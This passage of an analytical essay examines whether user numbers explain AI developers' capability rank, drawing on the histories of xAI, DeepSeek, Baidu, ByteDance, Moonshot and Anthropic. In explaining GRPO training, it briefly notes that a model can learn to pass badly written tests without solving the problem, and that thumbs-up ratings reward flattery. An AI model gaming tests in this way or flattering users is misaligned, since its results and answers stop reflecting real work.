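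The xAI case is strongest as evidence against user numbers as an explanation for capability rank. xAI fell 22 points behind the leader even though X and Grok together had 550 million users and its chatbot audience had grown by nearly a third in three months. It then gained 16 points with a single release, and its audience had not changed nearly enough to explain that gain. Its hundreds of millions of casual users may have improved Grok in ways the Index doesn't measure, but they did not keep it near the top.

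The evidence for the kind of use is weaker, though still better than for OpenAI, Google or Meta, since Cursor says outright that its customers' work went into the training. The improvement was also strong in programming. But the rise in factual knowledge looks like the effect of a larger model, and the new training problems could explain much of the coding gain. Cursor's traces may have contributed most of the 16 points or only a few.

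xAI and Cursor could measure the effect by training two much smaller models, one with Cursor's data and one without, since they have the records, the training problems and the computers.

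## DeepSeek: a frontier model before a user base

Meta and xAI had hundreds of millions of users or more while their models fell behind. DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, was little known to the public in January 2025, when its R1 model came close to the best OpenAI was selling. Within weeks, tens of millions of people began using its chatbot. DeepSeek's history can therefore show how far a developer got without a mass audience and whether its rank rose once it had one.

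### The audience before the app

DeepSeek's website had 88,200 visits on 9 November 2024, while ChatGPT's had 100.4 million, over 1,100 times as many, according to TechRadar's *Exponential growth but for how long*. DeepSeek averaged about 300,000 visits a day in December, according to Similarweb's *DeepSeek Explodes on the AI Scene, Challenging ChatGPT*. The company launched its mobile app on 10 January 2025. People downloaded it only about 285,000 times in the week of 13–19 January, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese DeepSeek surpasses 110 million cumulative downloads within one month of launch*.

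DeepSeek released V3, its main language model at the time, on 26 December 2024, and R1, which it built on V3, on 20 January 2025. Millions of people installed the app after R1's release, too late for their use to help develop either model.

DeepSeek did have some users, because it offered earlier models on its website and through its API. OpenAI needed only about 31,000 customer prompts for the last step of training InstructGPT, and a website with 300,000 daily visits could collect that many in a day. So although the case is good evidence that a developer can build a frontier model without a mass audience, it is poor evidence that one can do so without any users.

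### How close V3 and R1 came

These results are percentages from DeepSeek's technical reports on the two models. V3 answered directly, so it is best compared with GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. R1 reasoned at length before answering, as OpenAI's o1 did.

| Test | V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 90.2 | 74.6 | 78.3 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
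| AIME 2024 (a harder mathematics contest) | 39.2 | 9.3 | 16.0 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 | 49.2 | 48.9 |

V3 was well ahead in mathematics but behind Claude in science and programming. R1 roughly matched o1 on everything except science. OpenAI had already announced o3, a stronger successor to o1, but the public couldn't use it yet.

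A company's own tests can overstate how good its models are, but human voters on LMArena also put R1 close to the top. R1 had 1,400 points in February 2025 and o1 had 1,405, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). On the usual Elo scale, a five-point gap means o1 should win about 51% of direct comparisons with R1.

### Training without a crowd

DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, which came from ordinary web pages and e-books, according to its later paper on R1. It then post-trained the model on about 1.5 million examples. For tasks such as creative writing and simple questions, an older DeepSeek model wrote the answers and paid workers checked them.

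The advance from V3 to R1 came mainly from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek first tried this on its own, with no examples of good reasoning for the model to imitate, and called the result R1-Zero. Training repeats a simple cycle:

1. The developer picks a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a known result or a programming task with tests.
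2. The model writes several answers, each with its own chain of reasoning.
3. The program gives each answer a reward, for example 1 if the result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Training makes the reasoning in the better answers more likely and the reasoning in the worse ones less likely.

DeepSeek's method for the last step is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Many earlier methods trained a second model, called a critic, to estimate how well the first should do on each problem. GRPO needs no critic because it compares the model's answers with one another. If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, then the answer's advantage is

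Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a model answers the question "What is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100?" four times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,050 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
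| 5,050 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 5,000 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4,950 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

Training then raises the probability of each token in the first two answers and lowers it in the others. GRPO limits how much each step can change the model, so a few lucky guesses don't have too much influence.

If only one of the four answers were right, its advantage would be about +1.73, and each wrong answer would get −0.58. Training therefore reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all four were right, or all four wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model can solve only some of the time, which is why Cursor had to build harder ones for Grok 4.5.

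R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each problem during training, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to write longer chains of reasoning and to go back and check its steps, although nobody had shown it examples of this. Because a program graded the answers and the problems could come from contests and textbooks, a large user base would have added little.

This kind of reward also avoids the trouble OpenAI had with thumbs-up ratings, because flattery doesn't raise the score when a program checks the result. But a model can learn to pass badly written tests without solving the problem, and no program can easily check whether an essay is moving. R1-Zero's output often mixed Chinese and English and was hard to read.

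DeepSeek fixed this in R1 by first training the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning that people had helped to edit. After a round of reinforcement learning, it trained the model on about 800,000 more examples, then ran a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. Those rewards came from models that predicted which answer was preferable, and DeepSeek built the helpfulness model by having V3 judge pairs of answers. DeepSeek largely used a model's judgement in place of users' votes even for this part of the training, where public taste might seem most useful.

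### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million. On the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used, that many hours would take about 57 days. In its later paper on R1, DeepSeek reported another $294,000 for the training that turned V3 into R1.

The smaller figure covers only R1's extra training, and neither figure covers the full cost of developing the models. DeepSeek said the V3 figure left out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. It also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips; 2,048 H800s alone would have cost tens of millions of dollars. a16z's *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (2025) attributes much of the technology world's excitement about DeepSeek to the "headline-grabbing" figure.

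DeepSeek built R1 with strong researchers and a hedge fund's money and chips. The money didn't come from chatbot users, so R1 supports the explanation that resources matter more than audience size.

### Did DeepSeek learn from its rivals' models?

The main objection to the DeepSeek case is that the company may have made up for its lack of a user base by distilling other developers' models. In distillation, the model being trained (the student) can imitate the answers of a teacher, usually a stronger model. The teacher can also grade the student's answers to supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

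DeepSeek's own experiments show how well imitation can work. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba on 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1, and the resulting model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with extensive reinforcement learning instead of those examples scored 47.0%. Training one model on another's outputs, known as distillation, is common and legitimate when a developer owns the original model or has permission to use it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models.

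OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. In a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, it accused DeepSeek of continuing efforts to "free-ride" on American laboratories. Later that month, Anthropic published figures for three Chinese developers in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
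|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | over 13 million |

DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are only about 1% of the total, but they could still matter, since they equal nearly a fifth of the number of examples that taught the Qwen model to reason. Anthropic said DeepSeek had sought help with reasoning and had used Claude to grade answers, which would mean Claude supplied rewards as well as text. But an exchange is not necessarily a training example, and Anthropic did not show how much the exchanges improved any DeepSeek model. The figures also don't establish where V3 and R1 got their abilities more than a year earlier.

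DeepSeek answered the allegation about R1 in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, a peer-reviewed paper published in *Nature* in September 2025. The company said it had not deliberately included synthetic data (text written by models) in V3's pre-training data. It acknowledged that some web pages in that data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly.

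DeepSeek also pointed out that V3's pre-training text ended in July 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1. As a further check, it applied its reinforcement learning to Qwen2-7B, a small model from June 2024, which also got much better at reasoning. OpenAI had hidden o1's full chains of reasoning from customers, which would have made them hard to copy.

This is a good defence of the central result, that a model can learn to reason from problems with checkable answers. Other laboratories have since reproduced that result. It is a weaker defence of the rest of V3 and R1, because outsiders can't inspect the training data. DeepSeek could have invented an effective method and also benefited from its rivals' outputs.

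Even if DeepSeek did use distillation, that would be evidence against the idea that a developer needs its own mass audience. Distillation requires only a teacher model's outputs, and 800,000 examples are a tiny fraction of what ChatGPT produces in a day. Distillation would also make a rival's lead from user data less secure, because a competitor with no users could acquire part of what the rival had learned from its own.

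If ChatGPT conversations improved GPT-4o, and distilling GPT-4o's outputs improved V3, then DeepSeek benefited indirectly from ChatGPT's users. This would support the idea of a data feedback loop only if user data contributed to the particular skills that V3 learned from GPT-4o. OpenAI has given no measurement of how much user data contributes to general capability.

Distillation limits what the DeepSeek case can show about the most capable models. Someone has to build the first teacher model, and a student model that depends on imitating it will have trouble overtaking it. R1 is therefore weaker evidence than a world-leading model would be for Cotra's worry that a company could get far ahead in private.

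### The users arrive

DeepSeek's audience grew rapidly after R1's release. The Asia Business Daily, citing the Chinese data firm QuestMobile, reports 2.26 million downloads in the week of the release and 63 million the following week. Weekly users peaked at 97 million. Visits to the website reached 49 million on 28 January and fell to 29.2 million three days later, according to TechRadar.

The order of events fits the explanation that capability draws users. Publicity must have helped too, because few people downloaded the app before R1's release, even though V3 was already strong and cheap to use when the app launched.

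After this jump, growth was much slower. The estimates differ because firms count different things:

- BOND, an investment firm, cites Sensor Tower's figure of 54 million monthly app users worldwide in April 2025, which may miss many people in China and leaves out the website.
- QuestMobile counted 127 million monthly users in March 2026, according to 新浪网's *豆包月活3.45亿一家独大！稳居AI应用榜首* (2026), and 130 million in its ranking for the first half of the year, according to 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026).
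- The research firm Xsignal's estimate for June 2026 was higher, at 165 million, as 杜 and 罗 (2026), in *AI App半年考*, report.

In September 2026, the average DeepSeek user in China opened it 65.9 times and spent 136.7 minutes on it, longer than on any other chatbot in QuestMobile's ranking, according to 每日经济新闻's *AI入口大战接近尾声？* (2026). If DeepSeek still had 130 million monthly users, that would be about 285 million uses a day. Even allowing for the difference between a use and a website visit, that would be several hundred times the 300,000 daily website visits it had in December 2024.

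### What happened to DeepSeek's rank

If a large audience improves a developer's models, DeepSeek should have gained on its rivals during 2025 and 2026. It lost ground instead.

| Date | DeepSeek's model | Test | DeepSeek's score | Leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | R1 | LMArena | 1,400 | 1,405 |
| March 2026 | best model, before V4 | LMArena | 1,424 | 1,503 |
| July 2026 | V4 Flash 0731 | Intelligence Index 4.1 | 50 | 60 |
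| Mid-October 2026 | V4.1 Flash 1017 | Intelligence Index 4.3.2 | 45 | 58 |
| Late October 2026 | V4.1 Flash 1017 | Intelligence Index 5 | 32 | 58 |

In December 2025, DeepSeek released V3.2, its last major version before the V4 preview of April 2026. DeepSeek (2026) describes V3.2's reasoning as world-leading and says the V3.2 models reached gold-medal level in international mathematics and programming contests. But judging by Stanford HAI's figures, at least seven developers had a higher LMArena score than DeepSeek in March 2026. DeepSeek's gap to the leader had grown from 5 points to 79, enough for the leading model to win about 61% of direct comparisons.

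A large user base should help a chatbot most on LMArena, because the public does the grading. DeepSeek had more than a year to learn from tens of millions of new users, long enough for their conversations to affect several models. Those users may have helped raise its score, which rose by 24 points, but the top score rose by 98.

DeepSeek's V4 models improved quickly at programming while its user base hardly grew. V4 Pro's self-reported score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, rose from 12.8 in the preview to 62.7 in the official August version, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro正式版实测*. 杜 and 罗 found that the number of users reached its high for the half-year in April, when the preview came out, and fell back to about 160 million in May and June.

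V4 Flash scored 50 on the Intelligence Index by the end of July, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (max)*. Six developers already had a model above 50, so DeepSeek ranked seventh at best.

V4.1 Flash followed on 10 September. It beat V4 Pro with about a third as many parameters and at roughly a quarter of the price per token, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026). DeepSeek (2026) credited new pre-training methods and larger-scale reinforcement learning, and didn't mention anything learned from its chatbot's users.

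V4.1 Flash scored highest in several kinds of agentic work in DeepSeek's own tests, but *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续* (刘, 2026) notes that it trailed the best closed models in graduate-level science. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (Franzen, 2026), early outside evidence suggested good value for money but no clear lead in intelligence.

An October update scored 45 on version 4.3.2 of the Index and 32 on version 5, where it did especially poorly on the new science tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)*. Artificial Analysis found that it scored 13% on version 5's scientific research tasks, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra. It did relatively better on coding, scoring 28% on FrontierCode 2.0 compared with the leader's 46%. It tied for first among models that people could already download, but was joint seventh at best among all developers.

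DeepSeek may soon do better. In early November, a software developer ran his own 50-task test on what appeared to be an unannounced V4.1 Pro. It passed 32 tasks, up from 24 for the August version of V4 Pro, according to 快科技's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026). That would be a large improvement, but one person's private test of an unreleased model isn't enough to establish its rank.

### Chips, and how much DeepSeek wanted users

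American export controls held DeepSeek back by restricting the chips that Chinese companies can buy, so its fall in rank doesn't show that having users didn't help. Nvidia designed the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections between chips, to comply with the rules, but the United States blocked its sale to China in October 2023. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

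According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3.2, the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because DeepSeek had used less training compute. The company planned to close the gap by using more compute, and the report doesn't propose collecting more conversations to do so.

When chips are scarce, a large user base can slow a developer down, because answering users takes computing power that could go to training and experiments. DeepSeek charges API customers twice as much at peak hours to spread demand. Its service failed twice within a week in early November, which 快科技 blamed partly on rising use. These constraints give DeepSeek a reason not to want many more free users.

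DeepSeek has made little effort to win over consumers. Tencent, by contrast, gave away 1 billion yuan in cash to promote its assistant around the Lunar New Year in 2026, according to 杜 and 罗. DeepSeek also forgoes user data by publishing the weights of most of its models, as Meta does with Llama.

DeepSeek may not have tried hard to learn from its users. Its privacy policy allows training on what people type into the chatbot, but its published methods rely on other material. To train V3.2 for agentic work, DeepSeek used more than 1,800 artificial environments and 85,000 complex prompts, most of which models had helped to generate. DeepSeek may therefore have had a large Q and a very low η in the equation D = ηQ/μ, as Meta may have had before 2025.

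DeepSeek now seems more interested in programmers than in a wider audience. It gave V4.1 Flash special training for DeepSeek Harness, its software for running AI agents, and the Harness team advertised about 150 engineering jobs in September, 刘 reports. Harness was then at version 0.1.5, so records from its users can't have contributed much to the models released so far. If Harness becomes popular and DeepSeek's coding scores then rise faster than its other scores, that would be some evidence that the kind of use affects capability.

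Scarce chips make it hard to know how DeepSeek would have ranked without its new users. Other Chinese developers are a fairer comparison than OpenAI because they face the same export controls. Moonshot, whose Kimi chatbot has fewer than 100 million monthly users, scored 46 on version 5 of the Index, 14 points more than DeepSeek.

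## Baidu, ByteDance and Moonshot: the comparison within China

Baidu, ByteDance and Moonshot are easier to compare with one another than with an American developer. All three, like DeepSeek, have difficulty getting advanced chips, a problem Fortune (2026) dates to 2022. They build assistants for Chinese speakers and need the same government's approval to offer them to the public. They also don't have to compete with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which aren't officially sold in mainland China.

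Baidu, ByteDance and Moonshot have vastly different budgets and audiences. Baidu runs a large search engine, and ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. Moonshot is a start-up with about 300 employees, which Yang Zhilin founded in 2023. If a large audience makes models better, ByteDance should have the best models of the three.

### Baidu's early lead

Baidu introduced its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 and opened it to the general public that August. The company announced 100 million users in December 2023, 200 million in April 2024 and 430 million that November. These were running totals, which keep rising even if most people use a chatbot only once.

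Counts of active users looked very different. Ernie had the fastest start in China, but Doubao, which ByteDance launched in August 2023, passed it in downloads that year, according to Sensor Tower figures in Fortune (2024). By spring 2024 Doubao also had the most monthly users on iPhones, with just over 4 million, so Ernie had fewer than that at about the time Baidu announced 200 million users. Android phones and the website would add many more, but probably not enough to reach 200 million.

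The data feedback loop should have protected Baidu's lead. Baidu could also promote Ernie to the users of its main app, which still had 640 million monthly users in QuestMobile's ranking for the first half of 2026, 凤凰网科技 reports. Ernie had fewer than 100 million monthly users in June, according to Xsignal.

After DeepSeek's rise, Baidu made Ernie Bot free in March 2025 and published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models at the end of June. It had previously kept its main models closed. These changes did not return Baidu to the leading group. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis found six developers above 50 on its Intelligence Index, and Baidu was not among them, so it ranked seventh at best.

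Baidu's decline alone doesn't refute the loop, because if the theory is right, a developer that loses its users should fall behind. ByteDance is harder for the theory to explain.

### ByteDance's enormous audience

QuestMobile counted 157 million monthly users for Doubao in August 2025, according to Chow's *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China's most popular AI app*. QuestMobile's count reached 382 million in June 2026 and 419 million in September. The September figure comes from 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声 豆包DeepSeek月人均使用超65次* (2026). For comparison, TechNode (2026) reports that China's AI-native apps had 499 million monthly users in May, excluding AI plugins and the assistants that device makers build in.

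Much of this growth came from distribution and features. Douyin has more than a billion monthly users, and the investment research firm Sacra, in *Doubao Leveraged Douyin to Win*, credits Doubao's success to its links with Douyin, its voice chat and its image tools. Sacra also cites QuestMobile data showing that about 40% of the people who left DeepSeek's chatbot moved to Doubao.

People also use ByteDance's models outside the Doubao app. In June 2026 its cloud business, Volcano Engine, said the models were processing more than 180 trillion tokens a day, over ten times as many as a year earlier, according to 杜 and 罗. Xsignal estimated that 528 million people used Doubao's app or website that month. If all the tokens came from those people, each would account for about 340,000 a day, enough text to fill several novels. Business customers and automated agents must therefore produce much of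 the total, and ByteDance may not be free to train on what its business customers send.

Even so, ByteDance has far more use to learn from than Moonshot does, but its Seed models have not ranked correspondingly high. ByteDance was not among the six developers above 50 in July either. In October, five developers, including Moonshot but not ByteDance, had the best result on at least one of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' new version of the Index. The Seed models may have been just below the leaders or far behind them, and Artificial Analysis may not have tested ByteDance's newest model.

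ByteDance had plenty of money. It planned to spend up to $23 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, possibly including 20,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to Sacra's *Doubao Fuels ByteDance AI Buildout*. Much of that must go to serving hundreds of millions of mostly free users, so the total is a poor guide to how much ByteDance spends on training. A huge free audience also gives a developer a reason to prefer models that are cheap to run over the highest-scoring ones.

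### Moonshot stops buying users

Moonshot's chatbot, Kimi, became popular in 2024 for handling very long documents. Moonshot also advertised heavily. TMTPost's *Subsidies Can't Buy Loyalty* cites figures from the tracking site Aicpb showing that Kimi's site received 24.56 million visits in July 2024, well ahead of second-place Ernie. The article argued that the advertising was also a way of "purchasing training data", because every new user brought new conversations.

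In February 2025, soon after DeepSeek's R1 drew tens of millions of people to DeepSeek's app, Moonshot cut its marketing sharply. It suspended advertising on several Android channels and ended deals with outside advertising platforms, according to Pandaily's *Under DeepSeek’s Impact, Moonshot AI Significantly Reduces Marketing Budget*. Zhang (2025) cites people familiar with the decision who said that Kimi was growing well enough without advertisements, but 钛媒体's *ARR 3亿美元的Kimi，为什么还在追着投资人要钱？* says that Yang chose to give up user growth for the sake of the underlying model.

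Later user figures fit the second account better. Monthly users of Kimi's app fell 58%, from 21.65 million in the first quarter of 2025 to 9.03 million in the fourth, according to 虎嗅网's *K3涨价5倍、估值半年翻7倍* (2026), which doesn't name the tracker. The article attributes the drop to the end of an advertising programme that had cost more than 700 million yuan (about $100 million) a year. Kimi also fell in Aicpb's ranking of Chinese AI apps by monthly users, from third in August 2024 to seventh by June 2025 (Reuters, 2025).

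### Did Kimi's rank rise as its users left?

Moonshot released K2 with open weights in July 2025. K2 did not reason at length before answering, which held it back on difficult tests. A later version, K2 Thinking, reasoned at length and in November ranked second in the world, according to Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models*, which drew on Artificial Analysis' results. Only GPT-5 did better on tests of work with software tools.

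K2.5 followed in January 2026, when only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had higher-scoring models on the Index. Kimi K3 scored 57 in July, three points behind the leader, which put Moonshot third.

| Date | Kimi's audience | Moonshot's best model | Place among developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 21.65 million monthly app users | before K2 | no figure |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 9.03 million monthly app users | K2 Thinking | 2nd |
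| June–July 2026 | 10–100 million, app and website (Xsignal) | K3 | 3rd |
| Late October 2026 | no figure | K3.1 Pro | 4th at best |

The table doesn't show whether Kimi's audience kept shrinking in 2026. Xsignal's range starts just above the last app-only figure, but Xsignal also counts the website, so the difference in method could explain the entire gap.

K2 is weaker evidence because Moonshot probably trained it partly on material collected in 2024 and early 2025, when Kimi was at its most popular. K3 is a better test because it came out almost a year and a half after the advertising cut, and most of the recent conversations available to Moonshot came from the smaller audience. If TMTPost was right that advertisements brought in useful training data, losing that data did not stop K3 from coming within three points of the top.

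Other changes could have made up for a loss of user data. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, while K2 Thinking had one trillion. Moonshot also had access to about 20,000 Nvidia chips through Alibaba, one of its investors, according to Bloomberg reporting that 钛媒体 cites. KrASIA's *Moonshot AI sees overseas revenue surge as Kimi K2.5 gains traction abroad* reports Moonshot's claim that it uses about 1% of the computing resources of its larger rivals. Distillation could also have helped, since Anthropic's February 2026 allegations named Moonshot but neither ByteDance nor Baidu.

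K3's capability attracted users after its launch, when it ranked highest among Chinese models. Demand exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity, and the company stopped accepting new subscriptions on 19 July, two days after the release, according to Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026).

### Open weights and missing records

Kimi's app accounts for only a small part of the use of Moonshot's models. More than 70% of the company's revenue comes from its API. Its annualised revenue rose from $100 million in March 2026 to over $300 million in mid-June, so total use of Kimi models almost certainly grew after the app lost users. Whether Moonshot can learn from that use depends on whose computers the model runs on.

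Moonshot receives conversations from the Kimi app and requests through its API, although a contract may forbid training on the API requests. But it also publishes the weights of its main models, and whoever runs a downloaded copy keeps the records of those conversations and requests, as with Meta's Llama.

In March 2026 Cursor acknowledged that its coding agent, Composer 2, was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (Fortune, 2026). Cursor could therefore record how programmers used a model derived from Kimi. Four months later xAI released Grok 4.5, whose training data included Cursor records, and some of those may well have come from Composer 2 sessions. If so, the use of a Kimi-based model helped train one of Moonshot's competitors.

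Moonshot still benefits from releasing open weights. Under K3's licence, a company that sells access to models must sign a commercial agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months. In August, Moonshot was discussing terms with Microsoft, Amazon and Google that would give Moonshot up to 30% of the related revenue, according to a Reuters report cited by 钛媒体. Moonshot can also read public complaints and test results. But revenue and public feedback are poor substitutes for agent traces as training data.

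Baidu's decision to publish Ernie's weights had the same drawback. Lingua Sinica noted that Moonshot made a similar switch from closed to open models within weeks. Downloads can make a model more influential but give its developer little data to learn from, so they shouldn't count as users in a test of the data feedback loop.

### Audience, budget and rank

This table adds DeepSeek for comparison. The usage figures are QuestMobile's for September 2026, from 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026).

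| Developer | Monthly users, June 2026 (Xsignal) | Uses per user per month | Best Index score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 528 million | 72.0 | 50 or less |
| DeepSeek | 165 million | 65.9 | 50 |
| Moonshot | 10–100 million | 26.2 | 57 |
| Baidu | 10–100 million | under 20 | 50 or less |

Kimi had fewer users than Doubao, and they opened the app less often. Even with 100 million users, the top of Xsignal's range, Kimi would have had less than a tenth of Doubao's total uses. Moonshot's model still scored higher than ByteDance's on this test. Z AI was the only other Chinese developer with a score above 50 in mid-July, and its app was not among the country's three most popular either, which belonged to ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

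Money doesn't explain the capability ranking much better. Moonshot had a little over 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) in cash at the end of 2025, while ByteDance planned to spend up to 16 times that amount on AI infrastructure in a single year. Moonshot's small team seems either to have got more out of each chip or to have devoted a larger share of its resources to what the Index measures, but four companies are too few to tell which.

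Moonshot sells mainly to developers, so the kind of use its models get could have improved their coding. Its K3.1 Pro had the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests long command-line jobs, with 67%. But it scored no more than 28% on FrontierCode 2.0, where the leader reached 46%. If programmers' work had taught Moonshot's models to write better code, K3.1 Pro should have had an advantage on both tests.

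### Voice and video

The Index leaves out the skills in which ByteDance seems strongest, so a defender of the data feedback loop can argue that ByteDance's users did improve its models, but at skills the Index doesn't test. Many people talk to Doubao instead of typing. ByteDance also makes Seedance, a video-generation model, and Douyin gives it a very large collection of short videos, with records of which ones people watched to the end.

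This is plausible, and some evidence from the Chinese market supports it. Kling, one of Seedance's best-known rivals, comes from Kuaishou, which also owns a large short-video platform. But MiniMax built a popular video generator, Hailuo, without a comparable platform. Moreover, any benefit from Douyin's videos would come from the reach of ByteDance's platform and would not require anyone to use its chatbot.

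China Innovation Watch reports that the launch of Seedance 2.0 brought more daily users to Jimeng, ByteDance's app for making images and video. Because this growth followed the better model, user numbers for video tools don't settle whether a larger user base leads to better models.

Speech would be a cleaner test, because a voice assistant receives regional accents every day and written web pages contain no recordings of them. If ByteDance trains on what people say to Doubao, its speech models should have their largest advantage in accents that are common among Doubao's users but rare in commercially available recordings.

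## Anthropic: few consumers, many programmers and a leading model

Anthropic resembles Moonshot more than ByteDance. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and it sells mainly to businesses and software developers. Few members of the public used its chatbot, Claude, until 2026, but its best model led the Intelligence Index in November of that year. This counts against the view that the best models need a mass audience. It could support the idea that the kind of use matters, because so many of Anthropic's customers are programmers, but that depends on what the company learns from them.

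### First place with hardly any customers

Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead on Epoch AI's index in early 2024, just after Anthropic's first year of commercial sales. Anthropic took in $41 million in 2023, according to Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026). Only about 20 customers spent $100,000 or more that year, and Anthropic did not release its coding agent, Claude Code, until a year after Claude 3 Opus.

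This early success fits neither of the explanations that depend on users, because Claude had few professional or casual users. Sales of $41 million could not have paid for a frontier model, so investors must have paid for it, which fits the explanation based on money and compute. The evidence is limited, though, because Claude led on only one index and only for a short time.

Anthropic was a much bigger business by February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 took first place on the Intelligence Index. Its revenue had risen from $386 million in 2024 to $4.585 billion in 2025. Its consumer audience was still small. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), which estimates phone app use, puts Claude's share of daily chatbot users in the United States at 1.3% in December 2025.

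| Date | Anthropic's best model | Place among developers | Claude's share of US daily app users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 1st (Epoch) | no figure |
| January 2026 | no name given | 2nd (Intelligence Index) | 1.3% (December) |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1st, until Google retook the lead that month | no figure |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 1st | 16.6% |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 1st | 14.4% |
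| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1st | no figure |

### Did the better model bring the users?

In November 2025, Adam Blacker, who wrote the Apptopia brief, suggested that Claude might have missed its chance to become a mass consumer product. Its share of daily users then grew almost thirteenfold between December and July. As with DeepSeek, users followed the model, with downloads peaking in March, the month after Opus 4.6 took first place.

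But the improvement in rank was too small to explain the whole rise. In January, when hardly anyone had Claude on their phone, it was already close to the best chatbot available, with Anthropic's best model one point behind OpenAI's. Claude 3 Opus had also ranked first without attracting many users. OpenAI put Claude's share of the American market at 3% at the end of 2024. In August 2026 Claude's daily users fell by 7.0%, almost twice as fast as the combined total for chatbot apps, while Claude Opus 5 led the Index.

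New products probably helped. In January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent that reads files and operates programs to finish office tasks without showing people the underlying code. People adopted Cowork faster in its first months than they had Claude Code, according to Anthropic's IPO filing, which Rijo describes in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026).

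Anthropic also gives some users free access. It counts the computing cost of those users as sales and marketing, as 极客公园's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* explains. In the first half of 2026, it spent more than $3 billion on sales and marketing, which also includes advertising and payments to partners. Apptopia doesn't explain the rise, and outsiders can't tell how much of it came from the model, the new products or the marketing.

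Apptopia's figures leave out Claude's website, Claude Code and every other country. On this measure Claude was not far behind Gemini, which had 17.2% in August, though many people use Gemini without opening its app. Impressions of Claude's popularity vary accordingly. By Apptopia's count, Claude's daily users peaked in June 2026. That same month, on the day Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its prospectus, the analyst Nate Elliott called Claude "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform" in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

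Anthropic could not have trained Opus 4.6 on conversations with the people who installed the app in March. It could have used those conversations to train its summer and autumn models, but by then it had already led twice without them.

### Who pays for Claude

Anthropic applied to list its shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 26 October 2026, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The prospectus is more than 300 pages long, but 极客公园 found no count of daily users, monthly users or paying subscribers in it. Anthropic's sources of revenue are therefore the best guide to who uses Claude.

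| Source of revenue | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Charges based on usage | $3.796 billion | $13.064 billion |
| Subscriptions | $0.789 billion | $3.222 billion |
| Usage-based share | 83% | 80% |

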